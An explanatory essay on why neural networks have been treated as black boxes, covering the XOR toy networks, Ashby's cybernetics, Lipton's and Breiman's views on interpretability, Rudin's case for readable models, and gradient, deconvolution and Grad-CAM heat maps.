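# Why neural networks have been treated as black boxes, and what pictures of single images, units or moments leave out

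## What a trained network contains and what "black box" means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of additions and multiplications. The function contains adjustable numbers, billions of them in large networks. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples and changes the numbers until the outputs closely match the answers.

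Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every number in it, but people have mostly judged networks by their outputs and called them black boxes. Researchers who looked inside, many of them in computer vision (the field that builds systems to interpret images), often used pictures. One kind of picture marks the pixels of a photograph that mattered to the result, and another shows the sort of image that activates one small part of the network. Each picture covers a single case. Researchers disagree about whether a collection of such cases explains the whole network, or how training produced it, and the answer depends on what exactly a network contains.

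### Units, weights and layers

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, also called a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Each weight is the strength of one connection. A positive incoming number raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative, while a connection with a weight of zero has no effect. Most units also add a constant, called the bias, which is learned during training along with the weights. The number a unit passes on for a given input is its activation.

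Each unit turns its sum into an activation by putting it through a fixed function whose graph bends. If units only multiplied and added, a network of any size would be equivalent to one weighted sum, as Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville show in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

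Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The last is the output layer, and those between the input and the output are hidden layers. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, they are called hidden because the training examples specify what the output layer should produce for each input, but not what the hidden layers should produce. Training adjusts the hidden layers to produce whatever reduces the error.

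According to the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on an interval if the layer is wide enough, though the necessary width may be impractical. A reader can therefore infer very little about the rule a network follows from the number of layers and the number of units in each, because the rule depends on the weights.

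### A network small enough to read

A standard small example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The output should be 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. A weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant cannot compute it. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if x1 is off and fall if x1 is on, but a weighted sum gives x2 one fixed weight, so it cannot change the output in both directions. The weighted sum with the lowest average squared error outputs 0.5 in all four cases.

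Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues give this solution:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row the second unit's sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In the last row h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and 2 − 2·1 gives 0.

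This network consists of nine numbers (four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, all of them 1; two biases, 0 and −1; two weights to the output, 1 and −2; and an output bias of 0). Anyone can read all nine, but the rule "exactly one input is on" isn't written among them. To find it, a reader has to work out what the units do. For inputs of 0 and 1, h1 equals the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is zero unless both are on. The output is the number of inputs that are on, minus 2 if both are. The reader can then put the rule into words.

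The hidden layer also discards the difference between the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so nothing later in the network can distinguish them. The outputs alone would not show this, because the correct answer is 1 for both inputs whether or not the network distinguishes them.

These numbers are unusually tidy because Goodfellow and colleagues picked them by hand; they warn that training would usually not produce whole numbers. Even a small change can make the network much harder to read. If we multiply everything that enters the first hidden unit by 0.8 and everything that enters the second by 1.6, then change the output weights to 1.25 and −1.25 to compensate, the output stays the same for every possible input. But h1 now takes the values 0, 0.8 and 1.6, which do not look like a count of anything, and the revealing −2 is gone.

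### Training, gradients and checkpoints

Nobody can guess the right values for billions of weights, so an algorithm searches for them. It starts from small random values and measures the error on the training examples. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change if each weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. The algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then measures the error again and repeats the process. This procedure is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the standard method for computing the gradient.

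Suppose eight of the nine numbers in the XOR network are already right, but the weight from h2 to the output is −1 instead of −2. The four outputs are then 0, 1, 1, 1, so the network computes whether at least one input is on. The average squared error is 0.25, all from the case where both inputs are on. The gradient for the faulty weight is +0.5, which means that raising the weight would increase the error, so training lowers it. A step of half the gradient moves the weight to −1.25, and the output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.75. Each further step reduces that output by a quarter of its current value, and after ten steps in total it is about 0.06. Real training uses the same kind of arithmetic but changes all the numbers at once, which makes the path much harder to follow.

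A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. In this example, the network saved at the start computes "at least one", and the network saved at the end almost computes "exactly one". A training run is one complete training from one random start, and the seed is the number that fixes the random choices. Gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even XOR has other, equally good solutions, and that the initial values determine which solution the search reaches.

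### Where the term "black box" comes from

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book about the study of control and communication in machines and living things. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. He may apply any voltage to the inputs and observe the outputs, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby reports a real case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective, and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. In other cases the obstacle was practical. A telephone engineer who got puzzling test results from working machinery would not take it apart without good reason.

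Ashby then argued that the investigator's data consist of a record of inputs and outputs over time, and that whatever the investigator learns about the box is a re-coding of that record, "all that, and nothing more". The record may be enough to predict the box's behaviour, but it does not show what mechanism produces it. Ashby gives the example of a heavy wheel that turns in liquid on the end of a spring, and an electrical circuit with matching settings. If the middle of each is covered, an investigator cannot tell them apart with any number of tests. He also cites Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour.

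The same point applies to XOR. Take h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. This network also returns 0, 1, 1, 0, but neither of its units counts how many inputs are on. On binary inputs, one unit is active only when the first input is on and the second is off, and the other only in the opposite case, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce different hidden activations. The counting network and this comparing network give the same outputs on all four binary inputs, so tests of those outputs cannot distinguish them. At (0.5, 0.5), however, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. Testing a wider range of inputs therefore helps if the tester thinks to include one on which the networks differ.

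A few years later, Mario Bunge's *A General Black Box Theory* (1963) gave a mathematical treatment of how stimulus relates to response in physical, biological and social systems. Bunge called the theory "superficial" because it ignored the structure of the box, and he built it to show both what such an approach could do and its limits.

### Secret, ignored, or visible and not understood

People who call a neural network a black box may mean different things. The interior may be secret, like the bomb-sight's. When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights to itself, the interior is secret from its customers but not from its engineers. Or an investigator may choose to ignore an interior that is available, as Bunge did in his theory and as researchers do when they score a network on a test without examining its weights. Or someone may be able to see the whole interior and still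 not know what it means.

Thomas Fel, who studied large vision models as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, described this last condition in the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* (2026). He said he thought of a network "more as a glass box" because the weights, the numbers and the geometry are all visible, but "we just don't know what it means yet". The phrase suits a researcher who has the weights, but customers of a closed model can't see them. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Publishing the weights ends secrecy and deciding to examine them ends neglect, but even after both, the numbers may be as unintelligible as before.

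### What would count as transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model but may not show how it works. He further divided transparency by whether it applies to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm.

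A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The XOR network is simulatable, as its table of activations shows. A network with billions of weights is not, and neither is a weighted sum with enough terms. Lipton therefore argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

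A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, such as "h1 counts the inputs that are on". Lipton warned against trusting such explanations too readily, even in simple models. In a weighted sum that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so the explanation of one part can depend on the others.

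*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this for deep networks. Even the XOR network lacks this property. A reader can simulate it and explain each part of it, but cannot promise that training from a given random start will produce it.

Post hoc explanations include verbal justifications, similar past examples, pictures of what a unit responds to, and heat maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to one output for one input. Lipton observed that people explain themselves to each other this way, since human brains have none of the three forms of transparency. He saw an advantage in these explanations because they don't require giving up accuracy. He also saw that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

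The scheme leaves out quantities computed from all the weights of a layer or network together. These fit neither simulation, which requires a person to follow the whole model, nor decomposition, which goes part by part. Such a quantity might still be informative about a network far too large for anyone to simulate.

### One input, one training run, one checkpoint

A correct account of a network's interior may still describe only a single instance, which can mean one input, one training run or one checkpoint. These three senses are easy to confuse, but they are independent. For example, a study can average over a million photographs and still examine only one checkpoint from one training run.

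An explanation of how a network treats one input may not apply to the next. Lipton noted that changing a single pixel may greatly change a heat map. In the counting network, the output is 0.8 at both (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), but a small increase in either input raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Someone who had examined only the first point would conclude that both inputs count in favour of a higher output.

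A single training run may not show how much of a finding is due to the random start. A researcher who trained a network on XOR once and found a unit that counts might report that networks solve the problem by counting. Another run could produce a network that solves it by comparing the inputs, without a counting unit.

A single checkpoint, normally the last, may not show the order in which the network acquired its abilities, or any abilities it acquired and then lost. The nine final numbers of the XOR network don't show that an earlier version computed "at least one". Ashby discussed a similar difficulty with what he called inaccessible states, to which a system can't be returned by any manipulation of its input. One of his examples was an enemy mine that explodes when someone investigates it. Another was an animal that learns. It permanently leaves its untrained state, so a psychologist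 who wants to study that state again needs a new animal. A researcher studying a neural network can return to an earlier state by reloading the old weights, if someone saved them.

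## Judging networks by their outputs

Unlike a biologist studying a brain, a researcher who has a neural network's weights can run it on any input, switch off any unit and reload any saved checkpoint. The usual way of judging a network uses almost none of this access. The researcher sets aside a test set of examples before training, then runs the trained network on them and counts its mistakes. This doesn't require knowing what the hidden units do. Someone who needs a network for XOR can check its four outputs without finding out whether it counts or compares its inputs.

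Some people defend this practice on principle. Many more follow it because looking inside is slow and rarely brings any reward.

### Accuracy before understanding

Breiman (2001), a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, gave the best-known defence of judging models by their predictions in *Statistical Modeling*. He divided his profession into two cultures, both of which start by treating nature as a black box. A patient's measurements go in, for example, and survival or death comes out, but nobody sees the mechanism between them. Data modellers assume a form for the mechanism, often a weighted sum plus random noise, then fit the weights and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers leave the mechanism unknown and look for any function that predicts the outcome, which may be a neural network. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers, and he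 sided with the rest. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls that computer scientists had already largely ignored traditional statistics in the 1990s and gone ahead with prediction, often successfully.

Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a readable model are about the model, and apply to nature only if the two are alike. In his example, a statistician studying faculty salaries at a university fitted a weighted sum of 25 variables and found that the weight on gender was statistically significant. Colleagues accepted this as strong evidence of sex discrimination. Nobody had asked whether the data could answer the question or whether a weighted sum was a suitable model. Breiman wanted to know first how well a model predicted cases that had not been used to fit it.

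Readable models often did worse by that standard. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow the path to its answer. A random forest, which Breiman invented, grows a hundred or so trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by vote. In a test on images of letters, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and the forest 3.4%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His advice was to seek "predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

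Breiman's analysis of 155 hepatitis patients shows that he meant the second half of that advice too. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, reduced it only to 17.4%, while a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. To find out which of the 19 measurements mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among the patients and recorded how much the forest's error rose. Two measurements stood out, and a forest that used either of them alone had an error rate of 14.3%. In the regression, the largest weights relative to their uncertainty were on two other measurements. A regression that used only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, higher than that of predicting that every patient would survive.

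So Breiman got better information about hepatitis from an unreadable model than from a readable one, and he did it without reading the model. This argument is strong if the subject is hepatitis but weaker if the subject is the model, because the shuffling experiment shows which inputs the forest relies on but not how a hundred trees turn them into a prediction. Breiman acknowledged that he now faced two black boxes, his own and nature's, and that his was only slightly easier to see into. He accepted this because he was using the model as an instrument for studying the disease.

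In another experiment, he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, each time from new random weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. The result is a good reason not to assume that the inside of one trained network shows how the world works. But each network still computed its answers in a particular way, and someone who had to rely on one might want to know how it did so.

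The journal printed replies from other statisticians. David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. For example, records of past patients can't show how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors cut the use of X-rays by 10%, because the answer depends on the underlying process. Breiman agreed, but thought Cox gave algorithmic methods far too small a role. Bradley Efron objected that the whole point of science is to open black boxes. Breiman replied that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept the equations of general relativity although Newton's are easier. The comparison is not quite fair to Efron, because physicists know what each term in those equations stands for, while nobody knows this for the numbers in a large network.

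### Trust based on a record

Medicine provides a common argument for judging by results. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it because it worked, although the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. American regulators take a similar view of diagnostic software. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) point out in *Stop comparing spells* that the Food and Drug Administration will clear an algorithm that nobody can interpret, provided it performs acceptably. They disapprove, partly because the evidence can be thin. The agency has cleared many devices based on past data from a single site.

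The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi told scientists in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) not to worry too much about opaque networks. He said that people are also black boxes to each other, and that scientists trust their own brains every day without knowing how they work.

In 2019, Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this kind of argument into practical advice. She had asked colleagues why they avoided methods such as deep learning, and most answered that they didn't know how to interpret the results. Holm thought it was hasty to reject these methods altogether. She argued that a black box is worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one. In her own field, a program that outlines objects in images of a material's internal structure can get a few pixels wrong and still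 save graduate students many tedious hours of doing it by hand. A black box is also worth using when it gives the best results available, even if mistakes are serious, as when software helps radiologists detect cancers. It can also suggest new questions to study. A network trained on photographs of the retina could identify a patient's sex, although no one had noticed that male and female retinas differ, and researchers began to investigate how they do.

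Holm attached conditions to this. She assumed a user who knows the consequences of mistakes, and warned that networks can be biased, easy to fool and unreliable on inputs unlike their training examples. The comparison with aspirin is subject to the same conditions. A clinical trial tests a drug on people similar to those who will take it, and the molecule stays the same afterwards. A network may receive very different inputs a year after its test, and its owner can replace the weights at any time. A network's track record is therefore most convincing where conditions are stable and mistakes do little harm.

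mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post, goes further. It replies to a paper on the limits of black-box audits, dismisses explanations of algorithms as almost always nonsense, and recommends testing whether an algorithm harms people instead of asking how it "thinks". The post concedes that such tests give little help with fixing a fault. But it holds that auditors shouldn't be fixing faults anyway, since they would then have an incentive to find the ones they are paid to fix. That seems right about auditors. It leaves the engineer, who does have to fix the fault, in need of the knowledge that the auditor can do without.

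Computer scientists often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods with more computing power had repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Computer vision researchers had designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then discarded them when neural networks did better without them. Sutton advised his colleagues to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, which he considered irredeemably complex.

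His essay is about what to build into a system before training, and he doesn't discuss inspecting trained ones. The history he tells shows that learned features work better than hand-made ones, but it offers little evidence about whether people can understand the learned ones. If he is right about irredeemable complexity, the inside of a trained network should look messy, but people can test that prediction by inspecting one.

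### Why the habit took hold

Even with a network open, it is hard to interpret one unit at a time, because a single unit may hold a small part of many things. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activations across many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. In the counting network for XOR, for example, the pattern h1 = 1, h2 = 0 represents "exactly one input is on". Neither hidden unit represents this alone, and h1 is also active when both inputs are on. In Scientific American, Baldi compared this kind of storage to a memorised telephone number, whose first digit is probably stored in a bunch of connections between brain cells, though no one could point to the place.

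Changes in training also removed the intermediate steps that a person could check. Older vision systems ran in stages that people had designed. One program found edges, another assembled them into shapes, and an engineer could examine the output of each. In end-to-end training, a single network goes from pixels to answer, and an engineer has no correct values to compare with those in its hidden layers.

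The final answers, by contrast, are easy to score. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a competition to read handwritten digits, with 223,000 images from more than 2,000 writers. Researchers could enter any method they liked, and all the entries could be ranked by error rate. No comparable number measured how well the entrants understood their programs, and the eventual users had little reason to want one. Efron wrote in his reply to Breiman that the post office is happy with any method that gets the addresses right. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the whole field to such low-stakes tasks, including image classification and online advertising, and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

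Neural networks have meanwhile grown larger. In 2016 the roboticist Hod Lipson said that a typical model from his equation-finding program had a dozen or so parameters, while a neural network had millions. Large language models now have billions, and their owners often keep the weights private, so customers can judge them only by their outputs. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* attributes the massive investment in black boxes to their predictive performance and the small effort they require. It also notes that finance has resisted them, and that a US banking regulator has written guidelines on the risks of relying on models.

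In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the sociologist Bruno Latour observed that when a machine runs well, people need to attend only to its inputs and outputs, so technology becomes more obscure as it succeeds. He was writing about science and technology in general, but the point fits neural networks well. Once a network worked, people moved on to the next task, though few had decided that its interior was unimportant.

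Developers have also treated networks as black boxes when repairing them. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from what film-makers say when they leave a problem on set for the editors to correct. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". According to the paper, OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the network. Google Photos had labelled Black people as apes, and after years of failed fixes, Google switched off its recognition of primates altogether.

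Biderman and colleagues chose these two cases to make a point, so the cases do not show how often developers act this way. A more common repair is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. This changes the weights, but developers can do it without finding out why the fault arose, and they still judge the result by the outputs. Biderman and colleagues concede that for most tasks nobody has a better method. They propose studying how training produces such behaviour.

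### Early attempts to look inside

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes predictive accuracy as the traditional standard for algorithms. That fairly describes how people ranked them, but researchers also looked inside neural networks almost as soon as they could train hidden layers.

The 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made backpropagation famous included a picture of a network's weights. The network had learned facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship such as "aunt", it had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, and these units fed a layer of only six hidden units. The picture, of a kind now called a Hinton diagram, showed the weight from each person to each hidden unit as a rectangle, white for positive and black for negative,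 with a larger area for a stronger weight.

One unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. A table of test scores would not have revealed these categories. The network was given only an arbitrary unit for each name, and it learned the categories during training because they helped it answer the questions.

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, was too large for this treatment, with 80 hidden units and 18,629 adjustable numbers. It learned to pronounce English text by taking seven letters at a time as input and producing the sound of the middle one. Because of its size, Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed the hidden layer as a whole. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the activation of every hidden unit, which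 gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then used cluster analysis, which joins the most similar lists first and continues until all of them form one branching tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had programmed that distinction into the hidden units.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The individual weights were completely different, but the trees grouped the sounds in much the same way, apart from details. A description of a single unit would have applied only to one training run. Three runs is a small number, but many later studies examined only one.

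In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee by recording his own driving. The vehicle did well until it approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. Scientific American reports that he found the cause after extensive tests of the network's responses to different images. The network had been using the grass at the side of the road as a guide to its direction, and the bridge had no grass. Pomerleau's tests were experiments with inputs and outputs, of the kind that Ashby's engineer might have performed on a sealed box, although the story is often used as an example of opening the black box. They differed from an ordinary test score because Pomerleau chose the images to find out what the network relied on.

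Other researchers tried to translate networks into rules. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed their methods in 1995 and distinguished two main approaches. A *decompositional* method derives a rule for each unit and combines them. A *pedagogical* method treats the network as a black box and finds rules that reproduce its outputs.

The two XOR networks show how the choice of method affects which rules are extracted. A decompositional method would extract three rules from the counting network: h1 is active if at least one input is on, h2 is active if both are, and the output is 1 if h1 is active and h2 is not. It would extract quite different rules from the comparing network. A pedagogical method that tried the four binary inputs would extract the same rule from both networks, "exactly one input is on", and would miss the difference between them.

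Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed the best-known pedagogical method, Trepan, in 1996. Trepan runs many inputs, including artificial ones, through the trained network and grows a decision tree that imitates its outputs. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it agrees with the network, and obtained small trees with high fidelity on problems such as predicting heart disease. Breiman learned of a commercial use of the idea when he visited a money management company that picked shares with large neural networks. The head of the group told him that they kept clients happy by fitting trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showing clients the trees as an explanation.

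None of these methods scaled well to larger networks. At one square millimetre per weight, a Hinton diagram of a network with a billion weights would cover 1,000 square metres. Most of the squares would also mean nothing to a reader, because nearly every weight in a deep network connects one unnamed unit to another. The family-tree diagram was readable because each weight ran from a named person. Cluster analysis can handle more units, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg could interpret their tree because they knew the 79 pairings in advance, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model deals with.

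To extract decompositional rules, a program may have to check every combination of inputs, each on or off, to find the ones that activate a unit. There are about a million combinations with 20 inputs and more than 10^30 with 100. Researchers found shortcuts, but an accurate set of rules could still become about as long and complicated as the network. Trepan avoids this search by ignoring the units, but it still needs inputs that mean something, like a patient's age or cholesterol. A tree that tests the brightness of one pixel after another explains nothing, even if it reproduces the network's outputs accurately.

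### Models that people can read from the start

One remedy for poor explanations of black boxes is to avoid using black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged this for decisions on matters such as parole and medical treatment. She objected to imitations like Trepan's trees because one that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

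Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again after release, using their age and criminal record but not their race. Because race is correlated with both in American data, a second model could imitate the first quite accurately with a rule about race. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first expects a man to be arrested because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess defendants, of depending on race.

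COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. Rudin says three if-then rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests equally well. She sees no clear way for a company to make money from such simple rules, and calls the profit from black boxes a major obstacle to readable models.

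She considers the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data that consist of meaningful quantities. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable models let her team discuss the results with engineers and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy far more.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains this with Breiman's own discovery that many different models can do about equally well on the same problem. This happens in noisy problems, where no model can predict every case. For example, two prisoners of the same age with the same record may behave differently after release. A large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Rudin suspects Breiman missed this because the simple models of his day were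 too crude and the computers were too slow to search for better ones.

She acknowledges that the argument has a limit. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so there is very little noise, which largely removes the reason to expect a simple model among the accurate ones. She accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Her evidence is therefore strong for court records and credit applications, where a secret formula seems to me hard to justify when three rules can match it, but it has little bearing on the networks that most need explaining.

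Critics of her position reply that many real-world tasks have no adequate readable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes this argument, and cites the view that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* questions whether the supposedly readable models are readable. Someone who follows a decision tree from top to bottom can list every condition along the path, but many of those conditions may not have affected the answer, and finding the ones that did takes further computation. A computer can do this quickly, at least for decision trees.

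Language models can be trained to be readable to some extent. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit receives input from only a few others. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform a given simple task. In the sparse models, this part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well, and performance collapsed when the researchers switched it off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that such training takes substantially more computing power than ordinary training, and that keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

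## Pictures of single images and units in computer vision

Like the weights in the family-tree diagram, the first-layer weights of a network that classifies photographs are fairly easy to read, because each one multiplies a pixel. A researcher can arrange them in the same grid as the pixels and look at the pattern. This doesn't work for later layers, so vision researchers looked for ways to turn what happens there into pictures. They developed the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017.

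Researchers who made these pictures worked mainly on convolutional networks. A unit in such a network takes its inputs from a small patch of the image, and identical copies of it cover the other patches. The copies share one small grid of weights, called the filter. Their activations form a feature map, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. The word "unit" usually means all the copies together. Many networks shrink the feature maps between layers by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Researchers often trained these networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

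### Heat maps from gradients

Training computes how the error would change if each weight changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the weights fixed and computed how the score for a class would change if each pixel changed. Let S_c(I) be the score that the network gives to class c, such as "dog", for image I. If this score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network computes something more complicated, but a weighted sum is a good approximation for images very close to a particular photograph I₀:

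S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The heat map shows the absolute value of each of these numbers at its pixel's position: M_ij = |w_ij|. A pixel in a colour photograph has three values, and so three numbers, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

The training labels identified only what was in each photograph, but the maps also showed roughly where it was. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning method had an error rate of 29.9%, but it had used object positions in training.

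A pixel is bright in the heat map if a small change to it would alter the score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall. For example, if the two inputs of the counting network for XOR are the pixels of a picture, the heat maps at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) are identical, although the gradients are +1 in the first picture and −1 in the second.

The effect of changing a pixel is also different from the pixel's contribution to the score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and shares out the relevance R of each unit among the units that feed it:

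R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to the sum in unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. When the process reaches the pixels, their relevances add up to the score.

### Running the layers in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know what in a photograph had activated a particular unit inside the network. They set all the other activations in its layer to zero and then worked back towards the pixels, with three steps at each layer:

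1. Unpooling. Max pooling discards everything except the largest activations, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded where these had come from on the way up and put the values back in the same places on the way down.
2. Rectifying. They replaced negative values with zero, as ReLU does.
3. Filtering. They applied the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch it came from.

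This method, known as deconvolution, produces what looks like a fragment of the photograph, with the structures that activated the unit emphasised. Zeiler and Fergus made such fragments from the nine images that activated each unit most strongly, and printed them beside the original patches. In the second layer they found units that responded to corners and coloured edges, in the third to textures such as mesh, in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine patches for one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the fragments showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

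Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from the gradient calculation only at the ReLUs. A gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit was active in the forward pass, whereas deconvolution passes a value back if that value is positive. Deconvolution therefore recovers what pushed a unit's activation up but drops what held it down. In the counting network at (0.6, 0.6), the output is 0.8. Deconvolution sends 0.8 back to h1 and −1.6 to h2, then replaces the −1.6 with zero, so both inputs end up with +0.8, even though raising either one would lower the output.

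Zeiler and Fergus also used a simpler test that doesn't require access to the inside of the network. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the network's answer to "tennis ball".

### Grad-CAM

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, deconvolution and some related methods mark nearly the same pixels for "cat" as for "dog", as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues pointed out in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Their own method uses the last convolutional layer, where units tend to respond to parts of objects and the feature maps still show where those parts are. It first works out how much each feature map A^k matters to the score y_c, by averaging the gradient over all Z positions in the map:

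α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the feature maps with these numbers as weights and removes anything negative:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for "cat". A position where the activations are 4 and 1 gets 0.5·4 − 0.3·1 = 1.7 and is highlighted. A position where they are 0 and 3 gets −0.9, which ReLU turns into 0.

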